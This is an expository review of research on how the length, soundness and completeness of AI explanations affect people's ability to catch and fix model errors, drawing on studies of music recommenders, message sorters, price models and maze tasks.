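# Short or complete: how much explanation helps people catch and fix a model's errors

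## What an explanation must do for a person who corrects a model

Many people now oversee AI models by reviewing their output, which they can accept, reject or change. For example, a radiologist may check a program's reading of a scan, and a lawyer may review a brief that a language model drafted. Regulators rely on such people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). Under an optional New York court rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document is expected to review it carefully for invented cases (Williams, *From Process to Evidence*, 2026).

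Designers usually try to help the overseer by attaching an explanation to each output. The explanation may be a one-line reason, a list of factors with their weights, or pages of written reasoning. A short explanation takes less time to read but is more likely than a complete one to leave out evidence of a fault. Researchers disagree about which better helps people catch and fix errors, partly because they do not always mean the same thing by "short".

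### A misfiled message

In an invented example, a gas company uses a simple model to sort customers' messages into folders. One customer writes, "Your meter reader broke my gate. I have already paid the bill, so please stop the reminders." The message belongs in Damage claims, but the model files it under Billing. Each folder has a starting score, certain words in a message add points to it, and the message goes to the folder with the highest total.

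One overseer sees a single line: "Billing, because the message contains 'bill'." Another sees the full account:

| Source of points | Billing | Damage claims |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| "bill" | 1.2 | – |
| "paid" | 0.8 | – |
| "reminders" | 0.5 | – |
| "broke" | – | 2.0 |
| "gate" | – | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.8 |

A person who corrects a model must first detect that an output is wrong, then locate the fault, and finally repair it. Each step requires different information.

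To detect the error, the overseer needs something outside the model to compare the output with. Here the message is enough, because anyone who reads it can see, with or without an explanation, that the customer is complaining about a gate.

To locate the fault, the overseer needs to know how the model reached its result, including how much each part contributed. The one-line reason points to the word "bill". If the overseer removes that word's 1.2 points, Billing falls to 3.3, but Damage claims has only 2.8, so the message stays in the wrong folder. Genuine billing queries also score lower after the change. The table instead draws attention to the 2.0 points that Billing receives before the model reads a word.

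To repair the model, the overseer has to know which parts of it can be changed and what else each change will affect. An overseer who remembers that the model learned from the messages of one March, when the company sent out thousands of wrong bills, will understand why Billing's starting score is so high. If the overseer sets that score to zero, Billing gets 2.5 points and the message moves to Damage claims. Dragging the message into the right folder by hand is easier and requires no explanation, but the model will make the same mistake again.

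The steps of correcting a model can fail separately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observe that users have to find and define a problem before they take control to correct it. Gaube and colleagues likewise divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring fails if the relevant cues are missing or the overseer overlooks or misreads them. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority or skill to act, or if no workable action exists. People may also spot a fault and do nothing about it, as experts often did in *EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI judge of teaching videos. With AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, timing adds further ways to fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes cases where someone notices an error only after the action has taken effect, where an attempted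 stop does not restore human control, and where the people affected cannot undo the result.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a thought experiment that shows the difference between detecting errors and fixing them. Avery and Blake label images with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. When it is wrong, they label the image themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Avery ends up right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). They detect the same errors, so the difference comes entirely from how accurately they label images themselves.

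*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a model that first predicts concepts people can read and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of streaks in a skin lesion. An overseer who sees that a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has predicted a concept wrongly can replace its value, and the model then recomputes its answer. Researchers call this replacement an intervention.

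### What people mean by a long explanation

Strictly, an explanation's length is how much there is to read or inspect, measured in words, steps, features or concepts. But people also use "long" and "short" to describe several other properties, and an argument about length is often about one of those.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes explanations by two properties, soundness and completeness, whose names it borrows from formal logic. Soundness is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the system it describes ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how fully the explanation describes what determined the output ("the whole truth"). A later review of evaluation methods, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), treats both as separate from size, which it calls compactness. *Connecting Algorithmic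 Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) defines a compact explanation as one that gives only necessary information, and warns that this can conflict with completeness.

The remaining property is verification cost, the time and effort needed to check an output with the explanation in hand.

The gas company's one-line reason is correct, since the word "bill" did add points. But the word added only 1.2 of Billing's 4.5 points, and the reason doesn't mention Damage claims. Billing won by 1.7 points, so the word alone cannot explain why the message went to Billing.

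Making this explanation longer would not necessarily make it more complete. The company could add a chart of how often "bill" appears in old billing queries, five sample messages and a paragraph on the history of the word's weight. The overseer would then have a page of accurate information to read, but would still know about only the same 1.2 points.

The reason "Billing, because the customer is asking about a payment" sounds more sensible than anything in the table, but it is false. This model adds points for words and has no representation of what customers are asking. An overseer who believed this reason would look for a misunderstanding that the model cannot have.

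A short explanation can also be slow to check. Suppose a newer version of the sorter reads account records and gives the reason "Billing, because an old charge is in dispute." The overseer has to open the account and read through the statements to decide whether the message belongs in Billing. If the explanation quoted the relevant entry, with its date and status, it would be several times longer, but the check would take seconds.

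An explanation's soundness also does not determine how easily a person can use it to check a decision. Fok and Weld note that the numerical weights of a large linear model may faithfully describe how it decides, yet nobody could use them to check one of its decisions. Conversely, a line drawn through a maze proves that a route exists, however the program found it, though a line that runs into a wall does not prove that there is no route. They argue from this that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. That seems right for detecting errors, but it does not carry over to locating a fault inside the model, where a false account of how the model works leads the overseer to the wrong part. Fok and Weld themselves exclude debugging from their claim.

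### The case for brevity and the case for completeness

The brevity hypothesis holds that, for the same output, a shorter explanation leads to more successful correction for the effort an overseer puts in.

The main argument for short explanations is that people have limited time and attention. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that when a task demands more than people can process, they may accept the model's output without checking it properly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort and benefits of checking against the ease of accepting the answer, and their maze experiments support this. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, some people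 will skip it. Strictly speaking, this is an argument for making answers easy to check, and it favours short explanations only where fewer words make checking easier.

Extra detail can also persuade people to accept a model's error. When a model is wrong for a credible reason, each additional point in its favour makes the error harder to see. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, describe how an explanation that people find helpful can lower their performance when it supports a wrong answer. Simplifying an explanation can mislead people too, which weakens this argument against detail. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations, which follow the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that fidelity to suit the reader. She counts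 simplification among the most common persuasive treatments.

The length of an explanation also affects how many items a person can check. Suppose an overseer at the gas company needs 15 seconds per message with the one-line reason and 90 seconds with the table. The overseer can then check 240 messages an hour with the reason, or 40 with the table. If 5% of messages are in the wrong folder, the overseer sees 12 errors an hour with the reason and 2 with the table, so the reason is better if it leads to at least three successful corrections an hour. Volume is also a concern in AI research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the amount of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

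Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily judge without help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as research on techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones.

The completeness hypothesis holds that overseers correct more errors when the explanation covers more of what determined the output, because nobody can fix a step they do not know about. Kulesza and colleagues made this point about music services that justify each recommendation in a single sentence, which may leave users unable to work out how the system decides and so unable to help improve it. Williams describes a related problem with legal drafts. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but must redo the research to find a missing controlling precedent, because nothing in the draft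 points to the gap. Likewise, nothing in the Billing example's one-line reason shows that it leaves out the starting score.

Gaps in an explanation can also make people distrust answers that are right. Suppose another customer writes "You charged me twice in March", and the model correctly chooses Billing, but the reason given is "because the message contains 'March'". The reason is sound, since the word picked up points from all those complaints about wrong bills, but it looks absurd, and a careful overseer might well move the message somewhere else. A full account would also have listed "charged". Fok and Weld discuss a similar case, in which the recommendation is right but the explanation is wrong. The person may reject the correct answer, and even someone who doesn't has to solve the problem from scratch.

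Defenders of completeness also object that the arithmetic about messages per hour assumes the overseer repairs one message at a time. Removing Billing's head start fixes every message misfiled because of it, so one slow reading of the table could be worth hundreds of quick ones. How much this matters depends on whether the overseer is allowed to change the model.

Both hypotheses can be tested. The brevity hypothesis is false for a task if overseers with the same outputs and the same total time correctly fix more errors when given the complete explanation, without making more right answers wrong. The test needs a time limit because saving reading time gives no advantage when time is unlimited. The completeness hypothesis is false for a task if overseers find and fix errors just as well after someone removes parts of the explanation that helped determine the output, including the faulty part.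 If the shortened explanation keeps the faulty part, equal performance is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

Both could also be partly right about the same system. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that, for agents that use a web browser, listing every step in enough detail to expose errors overwhelms the reader, but a high-level summary can hide mistakes in how the agent carried out its plan.

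### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting or changing a right one. Both terms describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the model. A programmer who distrusts an AI assistant but still merges its insecure code has overrelied on it. An explanation can reduce one failure simply by increasing the other. If a warning makes the gas company's overseer suspicious of everything, the overseer will move more misfiled messages, but also more that were already in the right place. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, therefore ties appropriate reliance to telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

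Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI when it errs, that is overreliance under the outcome-based definition, even though following the AI was clearly the best policy. They would instead judge whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. That standard is hard to fault as advice on when to defer, but a study of correction still has to grade outcomes because its subject is what happens to the errors.

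The study must therefore include some wrong outputs. Pafla and colleagues repeat the criticism that research on explainable AI has picked out explanations of correct predictions. If every output in an experiment is right, an explanation that makes people agree with anything will produce a perfect score. Including a few wrong outputs doesn't fix this if the analysis averages over all of them, right and wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, give the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions. A person who accepts every answer without reading it is 90% accurate but has caught no errors. Their measure gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones. Williams asks for separate rates for how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

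Those two rates measure only detection. An overseer who moves the gate message from Billing to Meter readings has avoided overreliance, but the customer's claim is still in the wrong folder.

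## Explaining a music recommender and a message sorter in full

In 2013 Kulesza and colleagues tested how sound and how complete an explanation must be for people to understand the system it describes. They built a music recommender and explained it in four ways to 17 people, none of whom had a background in computer science.

### Four explanations of a playlist

Each participant named five artists. The recommender searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and took 20 artists from their favourites. It then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by those artists. Each tree ran a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, then voted on whether the participant would like the song. The eight songs with the most votes became the playlist.

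The explanations came on paper. Everyone received a list of all the song features the recommender could use, but the other sheets differed:

| Version | Reason for each song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty of each choice | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
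| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | A test on one feature that imitates the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers reduced completeness by leaving information out, and soundness by explaining a simpler model than the one that had chosen the songs. Even the fullest version printed only four of the 100 trees for a song.

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it, and everyone filled in a questionnaire at the end. The score for understanding was the number of correct statements about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who said the recommender used the singer's tone of voice lost credit, because the system had no such information.

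People with the fullest version earned three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium version to strike the best balance. The complete but unsound version produced the second-highest average, while the sound but incomplete one did about as badly as the medium one. People with either of the two most complete versions also named more features that the recommender used (5.5 each on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3).

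The certainty figure made no apparent difference, and only two participants mentioned it, once each. The flow chart was more useful. People rarely looked at it, but those who did were more likely to describe the process correctly than users of any other sheet. The sheets with the real trees, which explained one step exactly and at length, seem to have drawn attention away from the flow chart's short account of the whole process. People who had these sheets looked at the flow chart about half as often as people with the one-feature reason, and voiced more than twice as many doubts and questions as the other participants.

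People trusted the explanations less when soundness was very low. Those with the one-feature reasons gave the three lowest trust ratings, and they doubted that the explanations were complete, though these were among the most complete in the study. One participant could not see why the sheets kept naming loudness and never energy or anything else. People in this group also reported more mental demand. The researchers warn that people who distrust an explanation may stop reading it.

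Yet the same group rated its explanations as most worth the effort. The researchers calculated this score by taking two ratings of whether the effort was worthwhile and subtracting ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The complete but unsound version scored more than three times as high as the two less complete versions, and the fullest version came second. However, one of the questions asked whether the effort would be worth it if the recommendations improved, and participants had no way to improve them. The ratings therefore show willingness to read the explanations rather than any actual benefit from reading them.

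The study's main limit for the present question is that it measured understanding, and nobody corrected anything. It also had only four or five people per version, so one unusual participant could change how the versions ranked. The marking may also have lowered the medium group's scores, because its sheets showed a single decision tree, and the researchers counted it as an error to say that the system followed a single path through a tree. Finally, the conditions favoured long explanations in ways that would not apply to an overseer who has to check 240 messages an hour. Participants had up to two hours for at most eight songs, the music was based on their own tastes, and a researcher asked them for a reason every time.

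### Does understanding lead to better corrections?

An earlier experiment gives only weak support for that link. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, had 62 people use an internet radio for five days. Users could steer it by rating songs or adding rules, such as one to avoid music from the 1980s. Half received an extra 15 minutes of teaching about how the system chose music. This group understood the system better on both the first and last days, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how satisfied they were with their playlists.

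People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in those ratings. Their final level of understanding did not predict the ratings. The study had no objective measure of a good playlist, since only the listener can judge one.

### A message sorter that users can edit

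Sorting messages does have right answers. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) used that task to test explanatory debugging, in which a system explains each prediction and the user corrects the system by changing the explanation. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of models that users retrain through repeated feedback, calls explanatory debugging the first framework in that field to use explanations explicitly.

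Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which rates each folder as follows:

Pr(folder | message) ∝ Pr(folder) × ∏ Pr(word | folder)^(number of times the word occurs in the message)

The first term is the folder's share of the training messages, and the rest measures how typical the message's words are of that folder. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the folder's size sets its starting score and each word adds to it. This makes it the same kind of model as the gas company's sorter.

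The program estimates each word's probability from counts:

Pr(word | folder) = (*F* + *p*) / (sum of *F* + *p* over all words)

Here *F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The number *p*, normally 1, keeps a word that never occurs there from getting a probability of zero. EluciDebug lets users change *p*. Raising it from 1 to 10 for "goalie" in the hockey folder has the same effect as finding the word nine more times in hockey messages.

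Users see a cloud of words next to the message they have selected. A word's colour shows which folder it favours, and its size shows how strongly. A chart below the cloud compares the sizes of the folders, and a final line combines both kinds of evidence to show the program's confidence. Another panel lists every word the model uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add and remove words there, or drag a bar to change a word's weight. They can also type in a word to see how many messages contain it before adding it.

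The design follows seven principles. Explanations should be sound and complete but not overwhelm the user. Users should be able to act on the explanation directly. They should also be able to undo any change, because their feedback may make the model worse. The system should always honour feedback, since people stop giving it when it seems to have no effect. It should also show the result of each correction, however small. EluciDebug does this with arrows and by shading messages that have just switched folder.

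Kulesza and colleagues shortened the explanation by shrinking the model, because showing only the ten most important words of a model that uses 10,000 would have left the explanation incomplete. EluciDebug starts with the ten most informative words, since tests showed no gain in accuracy from using up to 50. The researchers also moved the content of the old flow chart, which few people had read, into the explanation of each message. The result was fairly short and still complete. Shrinking the model may be the paper's most useful idea for the dispute about length, although it works only where a small model is good enough.

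### What users achieved in half an hour

The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations and could correct the model only by putting messages in the right folder. Both versions began with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

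The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (of the messages the model places in a folder, the share that belong there) and recall (of the messages that belong in a folder, the share the model places there). A perfect score is 1.

| Average per participant | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
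| Word weights adjusted | 18.3 | – |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| Final F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 score if the model uses all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the model (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug's users made about 108 corrections, compared with 182 in the other group, but reached a higher score. Each of their corrections improved the model about twice as much, and they did not report a heavier workload.

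When the researchers retrained the models after the experiment to use every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group moved ahead, 0.94 to 0.87. During the experiment, that group's models could use only ten words at a time, while EluciDebug's users, who could add their own, ended with about 36. The researchers base their claim that explanatory debugging is up to twice as efficient on the number of actions, not on time. Both groups worked for half an hour, so which group achieved more in that time depends on whether the model can use every word. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that people may do better to label many messages where labelling is quick, and that their approach suits cases where examples are scarce.

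The test of understanding asked people to predict how the program would sort new messages and why, and EluciDebug's users could see a panel of important words while they answered. Part of their lead may therefore come from reading the panel rather than remembering how the model worked. They scored 6.8 out of 8 on questions about words with no obvious link to a topic, against 2.8 for the other group. But they averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size, even though EluciDebug had shown the folder sizes with every explanation. Most people in both groups got none of those questions right. The fault in the gas company's sorter lay in how it handled folder size, so a complete display would not have guaranteed that anyone found it.

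### Explanations or editing tools?

EluciDebug's users could see explanations and edit words, while the comparison group could do neither, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately. They used the same hockey and baseball task in two online experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails, with or without an explanation showing the three most influential words in each email. Some gave no feedback, some labelled the emails, and some named three words the model should use. The researchers applied the feedback afterwards.

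Labels raised a weak model's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Seeing explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. With a model that was already 94.4% accurate, feedback helped little and explanations again made almost no difference. These results count against the idea that EluciDebug's explanations were responsible for its users' success. However, the study wasn't a direct replication, because three highlighted words are far from a complete explanation and participants never saw their corrections take effect. Participants also had little need for explanations, since they could identify the right topic of more than 90% of the emails themselves and anyone who knows the sports can suggest useful words.

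With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect.

Explanations should matter more when the model relies on something the user would not guess. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), people without machine learning training improved a poor text classifier by removing irrelevant words that its explanations revealed. They removed about 200 words on average when a program chose examples that together covered more of the important words, and 157 when it used a less careful selection method. The wider coverage also led to better classifiers. Each explanation dealt with only one message, so completeness came from the choice of examples rather than the length of each explanation.

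Even experts can make repairs that only look successful. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine learning experience whether to keep or drop each of 56 words in a model that used about 6,460 words and phrases to classify film reviews. For each word, participants saw examples of its use and how dropping it would change the model's score. The model's F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the reviews used for this feedback, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on new reviews, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In the paper's simulations, such edits became more likely to do harm as the training set grew. That fits EluciDebug's success with a model that started from ten messages.

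The finding that completeness improves understanding has held up better, though fuller explanations can also confuse people. Later researchers applied the ideas of soundness and completeness to other settings, including advice to clinicians. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) explained a game-playing program to 124 people. Participants saw heat maps of what influenced the program, bars showing the points it expected from each move, both, or neither. Only the group with both described the program significantly better than the group with neither. But on three of the 14 moves participants had to predict, the group with both did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants who saw both complained that they couldn't tell which information mattered.

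The program also greatly overestimated the points it would lose by hitting its own side. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

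## Decision rules, flat prices and mazes: what makes an explanation quick to check

The music recommender's four explanations differed in many ways at once, so the study could not show how a single extra line or feature affects readers. Other researchers have changed one property at a time, in tasks where they could score every answer.

### Rules for feeding aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, timed people as they used sets of rules of different sizes. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could fall back on what they already knew. One sample line reads:

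calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains

The line applies to an alien that is calm, and also to one that is nodding on a sunny day. Such an alien wants either spices, or vegetables together with grains. Recommending carrots and rice would therefore agree with the rule, but recommending carrots alone would not.

Participants answered three kinds of question, in which they worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or judged whether the answer would change if one observation changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. They counted response times only for correct answers.

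| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, food version | Extra seconds, medicine version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's result | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input terms | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The number of lines and terms had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two versions, and repetition had no significant effect in either. New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, such as "calm or nodding", slowed people in both. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine.

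The rules either named each concept and defined it at the top, or spelled out the combination it stood for wherever it occurred. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled everything out, even though named concepts made individual lines shorter. The definitions added lines, but each extra line took about a second, which explains only part of the difference. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may make rules harder to scan.

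None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people seem to have taken longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot tests, asking for quick answers lowered accuracy considerably. An overseer with a queue of messages to check might therefore make more mistakes when an explanation is complicated.

Checking a recommendation also took 4 to 16 seconds longer than working one out from the rules. The researchers suspect that people first worked out their own answer and then compared it with the one on the screen, in which case the explanation saved them no work.

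However, the rules were never wrong. Participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules, not whether it was good. The experiments therefore measure how hard an explanation is to read, and Lage and colleagues leave the link to finding errors for later research.

### Flat prices, with and without the working

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people on a model that sometimes makes large mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with its help. All of them saw the same eight facts about each flat, and those who had a model saw the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature version was:

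price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat has. The researchers made up one test flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, but would have valued the same flat with one bathroom at $816,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each flat, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. They priced ten ordinary flats, then two with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

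People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices one-tenth as high, gave the same result.

It did not carry over to the participants' own estimates of ordinary flats, where people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Following the model would have helped them, because their own estimates were less accurate on average.

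In both experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom flat. The other unusual flat, which had two bathrooms, was real, so its actual price was known. People with visible weights estimated that price less accurately than people with hidden weights, and people with no model did better than either group. People corrected the model about equally well whether it had two or eight features.

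These results are a problem for the completeness hypothesis, because the fault was visible in the weights. The weights did help the researchers, who were already looking for a fault. They designed the unusual flats after noticing in the weights how much bathrooms raised the model's predicted price.

### Is information overload to blame?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the harm. One is information overload, where the numbers on the screen distract people, so they overlook the flat's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the two-feature model's weights were good at guessing its output, so on the odd flats they may have written down its inflated price before making their own estimate.

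In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates later. Showing the model's weights then did no harm. Both reasons could explain this, since people had already studied each flat without distraction and had their own estimate as an anchor.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which participants guessed the model's output. It used only two-feature models and included an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who saw no warning, people who could see the model's weights again stayed closer to its inflated prices. The warning moved estimates further from the model's, and seeing the weights then no longer made a clear difference.

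Anchoring on a guess therefore cannot be the whole cause. The result fits the idea that people had overlooked the odd layout, but two weights and a constant seem too little information to call "overload". If the amount of information were the problem, eight weights should have made correction noticeably worse than two. Seeing the calculation may instead make a price look justified. A warning could undo that effect too, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two accounts.

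Either way, a sentence about the flat helped people correct the model's errors more than any display of its workings did. But the researchers knew which flats were odd, and the warning named the exact features that had caused the errors. The researchers suggest that in practice a second model could flag unusual cases, but it would also have to detect oddities its designers had not thought of.

### When checking is worth the effort

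Participants in the flat experiments earned the same amount whatever they answered, which gave them little reason to study the weights. Such incentives are central to the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They put the theory in words, but it amounts to choosing the strategy with the highest value:

value = (chance of being right × reward) − effort

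Suppose a right answer in a maze puzzle earns 50 cents, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The other numbers below are invented, with effort converted into cents:

| Strategy | Chance of being right | Expected reward | Effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 80% | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Solve a hard maze alone | 95% | 47.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
| Trace a highlighted path | 95% | 47.5 | 4 | 43.5 |
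| Follow written directions | 95% | 47.5 | 12 | 35.5 |

This person will check the answer if the AI highlights its path, but will accept it unchecked if the AI gives written directions. In general, checking beats accepting when:

effort of checking < (accuracy after checking − accuracy of the AI) × reward

Here the limit is 0.15 × 50, or 7.5 cents. If the reward falls to one cent, the limit falls to 0.15 cents and even the highlighted path is not worth tracing. The path is also not worth tracing if the reward stays at 50 cents but the AI becomes right 90% of the time, because the limit is then 2.5 cents. People therefore have less reason to look for errors when the model is more accurate. The maze experiments did not test this, since they kept the AI's accuracy at about 80%.

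### What happened in the mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total, using mazes of three sizes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. When the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

| Maze size | Highlighted path compared with no explanation | Written directions compared with highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
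| 10 × 10 | Same overreliance | – |
| 25 × 25 | No clear difference | More overreliance |
| 50 × 50 | Less overreliance | More overreliance |

In the smallest mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the path saved them little work. In the largest mazes, the path reduced overreliance and made people's final answers more accurate. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation in mazes of any size.

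The comparison between the path and the directions is the most useful for the dispute about length. Both show every step of the same route, so they are equally complete, but a step through a wall takes more work to spot in the directions because the reader has to find each step on the maze. One weakness is that the researchers recruited the written-directions group later and compared it with participants from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two explanations.

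Two other versions made the AI's errors more obvious. In one, the highlighting stopped where the path hit a wall, and in the other it continued in blue. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it and each was shown about three wrong answers, so the true rate could well be above zero. The version that stopped at the wall was shorter than the full path but did not clearly reduce overreliance further.

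Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* ranks the two-colour path as the simplest of the explanations. It shows as much of the route as the plain highlighted path and adds a colour, so it is simpler only in that a reader can see the error at a glance. But a system can change colour at a wall only if it has detected that its path hits one, and a system that had detected this would normally look for another path. The plain highlighted path doesn't depend on the system detecting its own error, so it is the fairer model of a real explanation.

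In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. But the highlighted path had helped even in the first experiment, which paid no bonus, so the "reward" in the formula has to include more than money. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between more pay and more help, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions.

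The theory has been less successful with text. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because there seemed to be no large effect. They attribute this to the task still being easy with five paragraphs, since many participants just skimmed for key words. That is plausible, but it is easy to explain away a failure like this when nobody has measured the effort beforehand.

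### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld go further and argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze with NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical puzzles whose solutions may take enormous effort to find but are quick to check. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link in turn.

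Whether an explanation allows this depends on more than its form. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. If an AI instead calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may call the film terrible elsewhere.

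To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation enabled verification. They then looked at whether the person and the AI did better as a team than either did alone. The team did better in all five results where the explanation enabled verification, including the mazes, but in only three of the other 24, which include the flat prices. In those three, the team also did better without explanations.

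The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The two researchers judged verifiability themselves, after the studies' results were public. The tasks also differ in many other ways. Several of the failures involved predicting crime or income, where no explanation could show that a forecast will come true.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on the model for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the reverse of the pattern in the mazes. This is probably because anyone can recognise a wall, however large the maze, but judging whether a model has weighed the right features takes knowledge of the subject, which people have for easy decisions and may lack for hard ones. Fok and Weld accept that verification depends on what the person knows, so this result limits the maze findings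 more than it limits their argument.

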